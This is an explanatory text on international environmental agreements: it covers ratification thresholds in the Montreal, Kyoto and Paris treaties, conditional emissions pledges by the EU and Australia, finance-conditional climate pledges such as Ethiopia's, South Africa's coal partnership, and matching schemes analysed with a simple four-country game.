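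In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that Montreal's trade restrictions turned a free-riding problem into one of coordination, in which each country wants to join if enough others have joined, and that the participation threshold assured countries that enough others would. The threat to restrict trade with non-members was credible because members had their own reasons to carry it out. Without import bans, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty. If the threat works, members rarely have to act on it, since few outsiders remain. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the Protocol.

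The rival explanation is that the ozone problem was much easier to solve. Chemical companies found affordable substitutes for CFCs, and the US government estimated that the benefits to Americans, mainly fewer skin cancers, far exceeded the cost. In the four-country example, if paying cost 0.3 instead of 1, each country would gain 0.1 by paying alone, and the treaty would need neither a threshold nor a trade rule. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s, before the Protocol's limits took effect, look like what each would have done voluntarily in its own interest. The first obligation was also mild, since members only had to hold their consumption of the main chemicals at the 1986 level.

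Cheap substitutes explain the behaviour of rich countries better than that of China and India, where CFC use was growing and health benefits carried less weight in policy. Both joined in the early 1990s, but by then the treaty's members had also agreed on a fund to cover poorer countries' costs, and substitutes were improving. The trade rule, the fund and the falling costs arrived so close together that we can't separate their effects using the ratification record. Barrett's argument shows how the treaty's design could have produced full participation, but it doesn't prove that the design was necessary.

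### Kigali, Doha and the nuclear test ban

In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in many uses. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment (2016)* (2016) has two thresholds. The limits on these gases needed 20 ratifications and took effect on 1 January 2019. The ban on trade with non-parties needs 70 ratifications and cannot start before 1 January 2033.

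Separate thresholds make sense because the effect of a trade ban depends more on how many countries take part than the effect of an emission limit does. If only 20 countries had cut off trade with everyone else, they might have hurt themselves more than the outsiders. The amendment reached 70 ratifications long ago, so the trade rule is now delayed only by its 2033 start date. Until then, countries outside the amendment face the prospect of a ban and have time to adapt or join.

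The Doha Amendment's threshold failed less visibly, by delaying the amendment until the period it covered was almost over. The amendment set a second round of Kyoto targets for 2013 to 2020. Kyoto's Article 20 required three-quarters of the parties to accept an amendment, which meant 144 of the 192 parties listed by the United Nations. Governments adopted the amendment in December 2012, but the 144th acceptance came only on 2 October 2020. After the usual 90 days, the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed.

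Doha's threshold required 144 acceptances but no minimum share of emissions, so this delay wasn't caused by a large emitter holding out. Most of the acceptances had to come from developing countries, which had no targets under the amendment and little reason to hurry. Meanwhile, the EU pursued its own target through its own laws. Counting only countries prevents one large emitter from blocking a treaty, as Russia could under Kyoto's rules, but it can delay the treaty until governments with almost no stake in it accept.

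The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the strictest rule. It opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. India objected that the rule put pressure on it to join a treaty it had rejected. After Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. The treaty is still not in force in 2026.

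Because all 44 states must ratify, each has a veto, and none of the nine holdouts can bring the treaty into force by ratifying alone. This is the "nobody joins" equilibrium on a larger scale. The drafters required all 44 because a test ban without the nuclear powers would mainly restrain countries that weren't going to test, but they included no way for the treaty to take effect with only 43.

Most of the nine have nevertheless refrained from testing for decades. India and Pakistan last tested in 1998, and only North Korea has openly conducted nuclear explosions since then. An international network of monitoring stations also operates even though the treaty isn't in force. The threshold has kept the test ban from becoming legally binding, but it hasn't stopped governments from choosing not to test for other reasons.

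### What the Paris threshold left open

Paris met its threshold in less than ten months. China and the United States, which together accounted for about 38% of global emissions, joined on 3 September 2016, and the EU's ratification on 5 October brought the total past the required 55%. No single country's ratification was essential, as Russia's had been for Kyoto. Even if China and the United States had both refused, the remaining countries accounted for 62% of emissions, enough to meet the threshold. The American presidential election also gave governments a deadline, because once the treaty was in force, no member could give notice to leave for three years. It took effect four days before the election.

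Paris also took effect quickly because joining it committed a country to very little. Montreal and Kyoto set numerical limits, so a government that ratified either treaty knew what it and the others would have to do once the threshold was met. Under Paris, each country writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Countries must submit an NDC and update it every five years, but the treaty sets no minimum level of ambition and does not legally require them to meet their targets.

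Meeting the Paris threshold depended on which countries joined, not on how much they promised to cut. China counted for about 20% of global emissions toward the threshold, however weak or strong its NDC was. The clause set when the treaty took effect and left each government free to decide how much to cut.

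## National offers to cut emissions further if others do the same

Around the UN climate summit in Copenhagen in December 2009, several governments tried to tie the size of their emissions cuts to what other countries promised. The summit ended without a binding treaty. Countries instead submitted their own targets for 2020 under the Copenhagen Accord, a political statement. Some developed countries submitted two targets, a lower one they would pursue in any case and a higher one they would adopt if others did enough.

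The table takes its quotations from the official submissions in UNFCCC's *Quantified economy-wide emissions targets for 2020*.

| | Offer for 2020 | Trigger for the higher target | Who judged the trigger | Did it adopt the higher target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20% below 1990, rising to 30% | Other developed countries make "comparable emission reductions" and developing countries "contribute adequately" | Member states' leaders, advised by the European Commission | No |
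| Australia | 5% below 2000, rising to 15% or 25% | For 15%, advanced economies make "commitments comparable to Australia's" and major developing economies restrain emissions; for 25%, a global deal to stabilise greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million | The government, advised from 2012 by the Climate Change Authority | No |
| Norway | 30% below 1990, rising to 40% | Major emitters agree on cuts "in line with the 2 degrees Celsius target" | The government | No |
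| Japan | 25% below 1990, with no lower figure | "A fair and effective international framework" that includes all major economies, with ambitious targets | The government | No |

None of the four submissions named an outside judge, so each government decided for itself whether others had done enough. Norway eventually chose a 40% cut, but as its target for 2030. Japan's offer had no unconditional part, so it committed Japan to nothing if the condition was not met. After the 2011 Fukushima accident shut down its nuclear reactors, Japan switched to a target of 3.8% below 2005 levels, listed in the UNFCCC's *Compilation of economy-wide emission reduction targets to be implemented by Parties* (2014). The new target allowed emissions to rise about 3% above 1990 levels, the baseline for Japan's original offer.

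The offers also depended on one another. Australia's conditions for its 15% target included the size of the total cut by advanced economies, which would be larger if the EU and Norway moved to their higher targets. But the EU and Norway were waiting for commitments from countries such as Australia. A new treaty could have brought all the higher targets into effect together, but governments were making these offers to get that treaty.

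### No agreed measure of comparable effort

The EU and Australia both asked for "comparable" commitments without stating how to compare them. Countries measured their cuts from different years, and the choice of year could make a target look much stronger or weaker. Measuring from 1990 favoured the EU because emissions in its eastern member states fell sharply when their economies were restructured after communism. Other possible measures were emissions per person and the cost of the cuts as a share of national income. A UNFCCC technical paper illustrated how the choice of measure changes the comparison.

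*Sharing developed countries' post-2012 greenhouse gas*, a study by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, calculated what each country would have to do under several ways of sharing the burden. The EU's 30% target fell just within the range for comparable effort, but its unconditional target fell short. The climate bill then before the US Congress also fell short of the range for the United States. On these figures, the EU was asking others for a level of effort that it would reach only after they had agreed.

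Two years after submitting their targets, governments were still trying to establish what the targets meant. Abdul Aziz, reporting on a UN workshop in Bonn in May 2012, described a lack of certainty, clarity and consistency behind the numbers. A country that wanted to meet the EU's condition therefore couldn't work out how large a cut would be enough.

### Why the EU stayed at 20%

*The Limits of Entrapment* (Skovgaard, 2013) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews with senior civil servants. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, was drafting the policy, it wanted to give other countries a reason to set ambitious targets, but officials also feared that a split target would leave the EU stuck at 20% forever. Environment ministers approved the two targets in February 2007 without defining the conditions for the higher one.

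By the Copenhagen summit, the EU's member states agreed that other countries' offers didn't meet the conditions for a 30% cut, but they disagreed about whether to move to 30% anyway to revive the talks. Britain had wanted to move before the summit, while most members preferred to wait and keep up the pressure on other countries. In the summit's last days, the leaders of Britain, France and Spain supported 30%. Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, wanted the United States to improve its offer first, and the leaders of Poland and Sweden and the Commission's president opposed the move.

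The Commission twice asked national leaders how many tonnes each country could contribute towards the extra cut, but neither round produced a result. The EU had therefore made its offer before its members agreed who would carry it out, which gave other countries reason to doubt the offer even if they were willing to meet its conditions.

The European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (May 2010) again concluded that the conditions were "clearly not met", but it also found that the recession had made both the 20% and 30% targets cheaper. In 2008 the Commission had expected the 20% target to cost at least €70 billion in 2020. It now expected that target to cost €48 billion and the 30% target to cost €81 billion, only €11 billion more than the original estimate for 20%.

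Early drafts had argued openly for a 30% cut. According to Skovgaard, the published version was neutral because the Commission's energy and industry departments and its president's office objected. Supporters of the deeper cut increasingly argued that it would create jobs and reduce oil and gas imports whatever other countries did. This was perhaps a good argument for cutting emissions, but it weakened the conditional offer, because other governments had little reason to change their own policies to obtain the extra cut if the EU would gain from it anyway.

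Poland and Italy remained opposed, arguing that the EU produced only 13% of world emissions, that industry might move abroad, and that Copenhagen had already shown the limits of setting an example. In October 2010, environment ministers decided to keep examining the options and return to them by the following spring, according to the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010). In June 2011 Poland alone rejected a joint statement that meeting the EU's energy-saving goal would bring the cut to 25%. The offer had no expiry date, so governments could keep postponing a decision without withdrawing the offer.

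EU emissions kept falling, from about 14% below their 1990 level in 2009 to about a quarter below it by 2019 and more than 30% below it in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. The decline did not activate the higher target, which depended on what other countries did, not on how easily the EU was meeting its own goal.

Power stations and factories in the EU need a permit for each tonne they emit. Adopting the 30% target would still have made a difference because, without a tighter limit, companies could save the permits they hadn't needed during the recession and use them later. The Commission estimated that withholding about 1.4 billion permits from auction between 2013 and 2020 could deliver the permit system's share of the extra cut, which would have raised the price of the remaining permits. Poland said it could discuss a 30% target, but not one achieved by removing permits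 from the market.

### Australia's review of its own conditions

Australia had a more precise policy than the EU and an independent body to assess it. The Climate Change Authority, which began work in 2012, advised the government on its targets. In the Climate Change Authority's *Global action and Australia's role* (2014), it compared the government's detailed conditions with the evidence, including these two numerical tests:

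| Test | Needed for 15% | Needed for 25% | Estimates available to the Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at which greenhouse gases would stabilise, in parts per million | 510–540 | 450 or lower | About 550 |
| Advanced economies' combined cut by 2020, from 1990 levels | 15–25% | At least 25% | 12–18% |

The Authority concluded that the world had not met the conditions for 25%, but it was unclear whether the conditions for 15% had been met. The estimate of 550 was close to the permitted range but uncertain, partly because it depended on what countries did after 2020. The estimated cuts of 12–18% overlapped with the required 15–25%. Using numbers had narrowed the disagreement, but the Authority acknowledged that readers "legitimately might come to different conclusions".

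The government also had weaker conditions for any increase above 5%. These required clarity about other countries' targets, credible action by the main emitters, and settled rules for counting emissions. The Authority judged that all three had been met. Several industry groups, including the Business Council of Australia, disagreed because large developing economies had not promised substantial restraint. The Authority replied that a promise of such restraint was a condition for 15%, not for going beyond 5%.

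However, the policy only ruled out going above 5% before these conditions were met. If they were met, the government could go higher but didn't have to, and the policy didn't specify how large the increase should be.

The Authority recommended 15%, considering climate science and other countries' efforts as well as the official conditions. It also recommended adding 4 percentage points from unused Kyoto credits, for an effective cut of 19%. In *Statement*, its chair, Fraser (2014), estimated that Australia could move to the recommended target entirely by buying emission reductions abroad, for between 210 and 850 million Australian dollars. This cost was modest for a rich country, at least if cheap foreign credits remained available.

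A new government had taken office in September 2013 and introduced a bill to abolish the Climate Change Authority. Eco-Business' *Hunt sticks with emissions target* reported that when the Authority published its draft report, the environment minister, Greg Hunt, kept to his plan not to review the target until 2015. The government again declined to change the target after the final report, according to International Business Times' *Australia Not Committing To 15% Carbon Emission Reduction Target Despite CCA Review*. The Authority, which could only advise, reaffirmed in a later report its view that the conditions for going beyond 5% had been met.

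Australia did face one deadline, as it had undertaken to tell other countries by 30 April 2014 whether it would raise its target, according to the Climate Change Authority's *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014). The government could meet this deadline even if it decided not to raise the target.

### How much the extra cuts offered other countries

Even a fully credible offer from the EU or Australia would have given other governments little in return for changing their policies. Assuming the EU produced 13% of world emissions when its own were 14% below their 1990 level, raising its cut from 20% to 30% would have reduced the world total by about 1.5%. Australia produced 1.3% of world emissions, so raising its cut from 5% to 25% would have reduced the total by about a quarter of 1%.

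The four-country example shows the problem. Suppose A will pay 0.8 in any case and offers another 0.2 if B, C and D each pay 1. If C and D are already paying, B loses only 0.08 by refusing, which is its return from A's extra payment. Paying would gain B that 0.08 but otherwise leave it 0.6 worse off, so B refuses. Under a threshold of four, B's refusal would instead stop every payment.

*Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (2012) examined such offers using estimates for real economies. It found that a cut by any major emitter would lower the others' costs of reducing emissions, which widened the range of possible agreements. But the savings alone seemed too small to significantly change any country's policy.

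### The case for the two-step targets

Governments that missed their higher targets didn't necessarily break their promises. The EU's conditions were unmet, and its lower target protected it from having to make a larger cut alone. Conditional offers can also show negotiators that countries could agree to larger cuts than each would make alone, and help a government persuade its voters that others will share the burden.

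*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) tested how conditional pledges affect public opinion, using more than 10,000 people in major emitting countries. In one experiment, participants read about a hypothetical pledge by a foreign country. Conditional pledges did not make them want larger cuts at home. Unconditional pledges did, but only slightly, and only if they went beyond what the participant already favoured.

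The results supported the domestic argument more. In most countries sampled, people choosing between possible pledges for their own country preferred unconditional cuts up to the average level described as necessary to prevent dangerous warming, and conditional cuts beyond that. The EU's 20% was below the 25–40% that its own submission listed as necessary for developed countries as a group. If European voters in 2009 had similar views, part of the increase to 30% should have been unconditional. But these choices were hypothetical and made years later, and negotiators may respond to a conditional offer even when the public does not.

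### Would a sharper trigger have helped?

The EU could have made its higher target much more definite. For example, the part of the offer that concerned developed countries might have read:

> The EU will cut its emissions to 30% below 1990 levels by 2020 if developed countries' targets on 31 December 2011 add up to a cut of at least 25% from 1990 levels, counting the EU's target as 30%. The UNFCCC secretariat will calculate the total using a method published in advance. If the total reaches 25%, the EU will withhold 1.4 billion permits from auction between 2013 and 2020.

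This version has one measure, an outside judge, a date and a first step that follows automatically. It would probably have shown clearly that the condition had not been met, since the Climate Change Authority thought that developed countries' targets were unlikely to add up to 25% even under the most favourable assumptions. The EU would have learned in early 2012 that it did not have to cut further, and supporters of the 30% target would have had to argue for it on other grounds.

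A threshold of 15% would have been harder to apply, since the estimates ran from 12% to 18%. A published method would give one official answer, but a small change in the data could then move the EU's target by 10 percentage points. A sliding scale of the kind Heitzig and colleagues favour would reduce this problem, because a small error in measuring others' efforts would change the EU's target only slightly. Developing countries would need a different test. The EU wanted them to cut emissions by 15–30% from their predicted growth, and a country can make such a target easier by predicting more growth.

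Canada's offer shows that a clear trigger can achieve little by itself. Canada offered to cut emissions to 17% below 2005 levels, but would align this target with whatever the United States enacted in law. Anyone could check whether Congress had passed such a law. The Senate never passed the climate bill, so Canada had no American target in law to match, and its condition had given American senators no strong reason to vote differently.

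Precision can also make an offer harder to approve at home. Skovgaard describes how vaguely worded provisions on sharing costs and protecting industry helped win Poland's and Italy's support in 2007. An automatic reduction in permits would have given both governments something more definite to oppose.

Countries still submit targets as ranges, but the upper figure doesn't always depend on other countries' targets. In 2025, the EU pledged to cut emissions by 66.25% to 72.5% from 1990 levels by 2035, and Australia pledged 62% to 70% from 2005 levels, both without such a condition. Conditions remain common in other pledges under the Paris Agreement. In 2023, Aklin and colleagues counted more than 120 countries whose pledges explicitly depended on other countries' climate policies or on financial transfers. Low- and middle-income countries routinely asked for money or technical help.

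## Climate pledges that depend on outside finance

A country that asks for money in return for a larger emissions cut sets a different kind of condition from the EU's or Australia's. The EU would make its larger cut only if other countries cut their emissions too. A developing country's finance condition can be met by payment alone, even if the countries that pay take no new action at home.

In the earlier case where D gets only 0.2 from each payment, contributing leaves D 0.8 worse off but is worth 1.2 to A, B and C together. If each of them gives D 0.3, all four countries gain 0.1.

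No donor would fund this alone, since A would spend 0.8 to get 0.4 back. The three have to divide the bill, and each would like the other two to pay more of it. They also have to decide when to pay, because D can keep the money and do nothing if they pay first, and they can refuse to pay if D acts first.

### Finance clauses in the ozone and climate treaties

The original Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals ten extra years to comply, but it created no dedicated fund. The parties amended it in London in June 1990. The amended Article 10 set up a financial mechanism, and Article 5 stated that developing countries' implementation of the controls "will depend upon" that finance and on the transfer of technology. Some developing countries, including India, had wanted a clause that released them outright from their obligations if the money didn't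 come.

Article 5 also lets a developing country notify the treaty's secretariat if it has taken all practicable steps but can't comply because finance or technology is inadequate. The parties must then decide what to do at their next meeting, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country until they decide. The country can't release itself from its duties, because all the parties together judge whether the donors have done enough.

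Article 4(7) of the 1992 climate convention says that how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties" of their own promises on finance and technology. Article 4(3) commits richer countries to paying the "agreed full incremental costs" of certain measures, and Article 4(4) requires them to help especially vulnerable countries with the costs of climate change. None of these paragraphs sets an amount or a deadline, or says who decides whether the finance was enough. One can read Article 4(7) as a legal condition or merely as a prediction that poor countries will do less without help.

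The Paris Agreement says that developing countries shall receive support and that more support will allow them to aim higher. Governments introduced conditional NDCs when they wrote their pledges; the agreement doesn't mention them.

### How the Multilateral Fund pays for cuts

The Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991, pays the agreed incremental costs of developing countries' compliance with the Montreal Protocol, meaning the extra cost of avoiding the controlled chemicals. For example, a refrigerator factory might need $1 million of new equipment and spend $200,000 more on ingredients during the switch, but save $150,000 on maintenance. Its incremental cost would be $1.05 million. The owner would pay for any expansion of the production line.

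A UN agency or the World Bank usually prepares the proposal with the government, and the Fund's staff check the costs. An executive committee of seven developing and seven developed countries then decides. If the members can't agree, a proposal needs a majority vote in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can impose a price on the other.

For larger programmes, a country accepts a yearly limit on its production or use of the chemicals and receives the money in instalments after independent checks. In 1999 China agreed to close its CFC production in this way for $150 million over about a decade. Instalments limit what either side can lose, because a donor risks one year's payment if the country misses its limit, and the country can keep its remaining factories open if the payments stop.

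Donors refill the Fund every three years, and their shares broadly follow the scale that sets contributions to the UN's budget, which settles most of the argument over who pays what. The Fund's budget grew from $240 million for the first three years to $965 million for 2024–2026, and it has received more than $4 billion since it began. The committee refused to pay for converting factories built after July 1995, because otherwise a company could have built one just to be paid to convert it.

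The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund had advantages that climate finance lacks. Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were becoming cheaper, the number of factories was manageable, and the protocol's trade rules gave countries a separate reason to comply.

### What conditional NDCs ask for

Pauw, Castro and colleagues (2020) published the first systematic study of conditional NDCs, *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement*. They examined the 168 NDCs that governments had submitted by June 2019 and found that most developing countries made their contributions depend on finance, technology or help with training and administration. They warned that the number of conditional pledges might make them hard to carry out.

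Conditional pledges remain common. Of the 64 new NDCs governments submitted between January 2024 and September 2025, 67% had conditional elements, according to the campaign group 350.org's summary of the UN's findings, *UN Report on Countries Climate Targets (NDCs) offers “hope and stark warning”* (2025).

Many of the requests for support are vague. UNFCCC's *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement* (2024) found that 69% of the parties to the agreement said they needed international finance, but only 46% estimated how much, often as a single total for the whole period. Only a third quantified their technology needs.

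UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) puts the needs that countries have costed at about $1.97 trillion, of which $1.34 trillion is for cutting emissions and most of the rest is for adapting to climate change. By 350.org's breakdown, about $1.07 trillion of the total would come from abroad and $214 billion from domestic sources. The other $682 billion, about a third of the total, has no source specified, so donors can't tell whether they are being asked to provide it.

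### How much the conditional parts would add

The table compares estimates from the 2024 report with those from two later reports. UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025) is an update issued in November 2025. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) is the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP's) yearly comparison of pledges with climate goals.

| Estimate | Unconditional parts only | Conditional parts as well |
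|---|---|---|
| World emissions in 2030, compared with 2019 (UNFCCC, 2024) | 0.8% higher | 5.9% lower |
| Emissions in 2035 of 113 parties with new NDCs, compared with 2019 (UNFCCC, 2025) | 10% lower | 14% lower |
| Warming this century (UNEP, 2025) | 2.5°C | 2.3°C |

According to the 2024 figures, world emissions would fall by 2030 only if the conditional parts of the pledges were carried out, but these would close only a small part of the gap to the Paris goals. UNEP estimated in its 2025 report that unconditional pledges would leave 2030 emissions about 12 billion tonnes too high for a 2°C path and 20 billion too high for 1.5°C. Conditional pledges would reduce each gap by only about 2 billion tonnes.

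The UNFCCC's 2026 report, published in October, covers 127 new NDCs from 154 parties, according to The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026). The UNFCCC projects that world emissions in 2035 will be 6% below their 2019 level, or 9% below if countries also carry out the conditional parts of their pledges. In earlier editions, its headline figure was an average of the results with and without the conditional parts. If the 6% is also an average, the unconditional parts alone would cut emissions by only about 3%, and the conditional parts would add about 6 percentage points.

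UNEP's 2026 report projects 2.6°C of warming if countries fully implement their pledges. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* (2026) reports that Anne Olhoff, a co-author, attributed the worse outlook to the United States leaving the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. The worse outlook is not evidence that developing countries withdrew their offers.

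### Ethiopia's two targets

Ethiopia's 2021 NDC illustrates how large the conditional part of a pledge can be. It gives these figures, with emissions in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

| | Emissions in 2030 | Cut from projected level | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 403.5 | | |
| Unconditional target | 347.3 | 14% | $63.2 billion, from Ethiopia |
| Full target | 125.8 | 68.8% | $316 billion, including $252.8 billion from abroad |

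The cost covers about ten years and includes $40.5 billion for adaptation. Ethiopia was asking for roughly $25 billion a year from abroad, more than a fifth of its annual economic output at the time. Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, estimated that Ethiopia received about $1.7 billion a year in climate finance from all sources in 2019 and 2020. Donors would have had to increase their support many times over to meet the request, though the estimate predates the NDC and so doesn't show that they rejected it.

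Ethiopia's own share is 20% of both the emissions cut and the cost. This suggests that the government divided a single programme by share of funding rather than listing separate measures that would go ahead without help. A donor that offered half the money couldn't tell from these figures which measures it was funding, or whether Ethiopia would then have to deliver half the conditional cut.

The starting point for measuring cuts is also a forecast. If emissions would have reached only 350 million tonnes without new measures, Ethiopia could meet its unconditional target by doing almost nothing, and donors would be paying for part of a reduction that wasn't needed.

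### The $300 billion goal

Donors have promised money collectively, not in response to particular countries' pledges. At the UN climate conference in Baku in November 2024, governments set a goal of at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. This replaced a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020, which donors first reached in 2022. Public and private money, loans and grants, and finance through development banks can all count toward the new goal.

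Unlike the Multilateral Fund, the $300 billion goal doesn't assign each donor a share. It also doesn't specify how much each recipient gets. Donors could therefore reach the goal without meeting Ethiopia's condition, and Ethiopia can't point to any one government that has failed to pay its share.

Countries were off track by November 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Rich countries fall well short of climate funding* (2026). There is little evidence on delivery so far. Developed countries' funding for adaptation rose by $1 billion to $28.2 billion in 2024, but adaptation is only one part of climate finance, and most of that year had passed before the Baku conference. Because the goal applies to 2035, a government that has paid little by 2026 can still say it intends to comply.

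Only part of the world's climate finance helps meet these conditions. The total averaged $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026), but it includes private investment in renewable power and households' spending on electric cars and heat pumps. Much of this money is spent in rich countries and China, where it doesn't help meet, for example, an African government's condition for outside finance.

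### South Africa's coal agreement

A Just Energy Transition Partnership is a closer match for the deal between D and its donors. In these agreements, richer governments offer a coal-dependent country finance to move to cleaner power. South Africa concluded the first in November 2021 with Britain, France, Germany, the United States and the EU, which together offered $8.5 billion over three to five years. South Africa was to retire coal power stations sooner and bring its emissions as low as possible within the range in its NDC. The partners estimated that this could prevent 1 to 1.5 billion tonnes of emissions over 20 years.

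The declaration named the donors and the sum, which made it more definite than most conditional NDCs, but it didn't set a payment for each station closed. Only about 4% of the $8.5 billion was grants, and most of the rest was loans. South Africa's own investment plan put the cost at about $98 billion over five years, more than eleven times the offer.

Both sides have since changed their commitments. South Africa closed the Komati coal station in 2022, but during severe power shortages it reconsidered further closures, and in 2024 the state power company, Eskom, decided to keep three other coal stations running until 2030. Donors did not cancel the agreement. In June 2025 the Climate Investment Funds, which channel donors' money through development banks, approved a $500 million plan with the later closure dates.

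The United States had left the partnership three months earlier, after a change of government. Other donors had joined or raised their offers by then, so the pledges still came to about $12.8 billion, down from $13.8 billion. In 2026 the partnership continues without the United States, and the original offer is reaching the end of its maximum term. The three stations have about four more years to run.

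Both sides failed to keep to the original terms, but neither failure released the other side from its commitments. South Africa's blackouts were a serious reason for delay, and this flexibility kept the partnership going when strict conditions might have ended it. But the flexibility also weakened the incentive to close power stations on time, because a country has less to lose by missing a deadline if it expects donors to accept a new one.

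### A fair condition or an unanswered request

Supporters of conditional NDCs argue that rich countries caused most of the warming so far and promised in 1992 to help with the costs. A poor country that borrows to cut emissions may have to spend less on schools or hospitals, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Supporters see the condition as putting Article 4(7) into practice. It also shows donors what further cuts their money could fund, and a government that offered the full cut unconditionally would give up its main argument for support.

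The objection to conditional NDCs is that no donor has accepted most of them. In the UNFCCC's 2024 count, only 6% of parties mentioned providing finance for other countries' NDCs. The recipient sets both the price and the amount of work in a conditional NDC, and donors have no duty to respond. Under the Multilateral Fund, by contrast, donors and recipients agree on a price before work begins.

Pickering, Pauw and colleagues, who also conducted the 2020 study, suggested in a summary for a policy blog, *Conditions (and risks) attached* (2019), that countries able to provide support could outline in their own NDCs what they planned to give. Pauw, Bhasin and colleagues added in a companion piece, *Uncertainty about conditional NDCs heightens risks to the Paris Agreement* (2019), that this would recognise support as a contribution towards the agreement's goals and reassure developing countries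 that they could carry out more ambitious pledges. These outlines would help, but a recipient would still need to know how much of the support it would receive.

Checking whether a condition has been met is also difficult. Hindustan Times' *Transparency reports show huge finance gap but progress on Paris Agreement* (2025) reports that, under the agreement's reporting rules, 37 developing countries said they needed about $3.4 trillion in total, mostly before 2030, while 49 reported receiving $60.84 billion. The two groups of countries are different, and several countries were still building systems to track what they received. Finance is almost certainly far below the stated needs, but we can't tell from these figures whether a particular country has received what it asked for.

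Making a pledge conditional on finance may give some countries more bargaining power than others. China and India could bargain for ozone finance because their growing use of CFCs threatened to undo other countries' cuts. Ethiopia's conditional cut equals about 0.4% of world emissions, so each donor would gain little from it, and donors can refuse without endangering the wider effort.

### Cheap measures with a condition attached

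A finance condition also gives governments a reason to ask for money for things they would do anyway. If a new solar plant would save a country money, its government gains more by listing the plant as conditional and getting a donor to pay. The threat not to build it isn't very credible, since the country would lose the savings, but a donor may not know about them.

There is some reason to doubt that all conditional measures need outside finance. Among low-cost measures, the UNFCCC found that countries most often attached conditions to planting and restoring forests, cutting methane from waste, using solar energy, and installing efficient lighting and appliances. Yet it reported that more than four-fifths of the emissions cuts available worldwide from solar energy at under $20 a tonne would save money over the equipment's lifetime.

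However, those are global estimates, and a measure that pays for itself in Germany may not do so in Ethiopia, where borrowing costs more. Suppose a solar plant costs $1 million, lasts 20 years and produces electricity worth $100,000 a year after running costs. With a loan at 5% interest, the yearly repayment is about $80,000 and the plant makes a profit. At 12%, the repayment is about $134,000 and the plant loses money. A government facing the higher rate does need outside finance, but a low-interest loan would be enough, and a grant for the full cost would be more than it needs.

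A donor can tell the two cases apart only by examining the particular plant and the loans available for it. The Multilateral Fund makes this kind of check when it subtracts a factory's expected savings before agreeing to pay. Nobody checks an NDC this way before a government submits it.

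## Matching and rebate schemes for raising contributions

The Multilateral Fund pays an agreed price for particular pieces of work. In a matching scheme, one party instead promises in advance to add a set amount for each unit another party contributes. This amount is the matching rate. An employer that adds $1 for every $1 its staff give to charity has a matching rate of 1.

In the four-country example, a payment of 1 returns only 0.4 to the country that makes it. Suppose B, C and D each promise to add 0.6 for every 1 that A pays. A's payment then triggers another 1.8, for a total of 2.8, and A gets back 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.12, a gain of 0.12. Each of the other three pays 0.6 and also gets 1.12, a gain of 0.52.

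The matches work like a price cut. A used to pay 1 for each unit of the shared project and now pays 1/2.8, or about 0.36, less than the 0.4 that a unit is worth to it. More generally, suppose there are n countries, each unit returns r to every country, and every country matches the others' contributions at rate m. A country then gains by giving if r × [1 + (n − 1)m] is greater than 1, or equivalently if m is greater than (1 − r) / [r(n − 1)]. For the four countries, the threshold is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. If the group grew to 16 while each unit still produced 1.6 in total, each country would get 0.1 per unit, and the rate would have to exceed 0.6.

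Participants can also all match one another's contributions. If four countries each have 1 to spend and match the others' direct contributions at 0.6, each gives about 0.36 directly and spends the other 0.64 on matching. Each country pays 1 and gains 0.6, as it would under a threshold of four.

### Why a country would offer to match

In *Understanding Collective Action* (1978), the economist Joel Guttman had each party choose its matching rate for its own benefit. In his two-stage game, everyone first announces a rate at the same time. Once they know all the rates, they decide how much to give directly, and the matches follow automatically. Guttman predicted that identical, perfectly informed actors would provide the efficient amount of the shared good without coercion.

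Suppose B, C and D have each announced a rate just above 0.5. If A does the same, all four have a reason to give. If A announces zero, each of the others can expect matches of only about 1 and a return of 0.8 for each unit it gives, so it gives nothing. A's offer therefore determines whether the others give, and A does best by offering to match.

But this depends on what the others have announced. If B, C and D had each offered a rate of 1, they would still give even if A offered nothing, because each unit one of them gave would return 1.2 to the giver. A would then free ride, like the country left out of a three-member treaty. If B, C and D had offered nothing, A would need a rate of 1.5 to persuade them to give, and would pay 1.5 to get 1 back. So "nobody matches" is also an equilibrium, at least in this simple example.

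The example is unusual in that a country wants to give either everything or nothing. In Guttman's models, each extra unit brings less benefit than the last, so countries also choose how much to give. The efficient matching rate is then 1. With four identical countries, a rate of 1 means each pays a quarter of the cost of another unit, so all of them want to stop when the combined benefit of one more unit no longer covers its cost.

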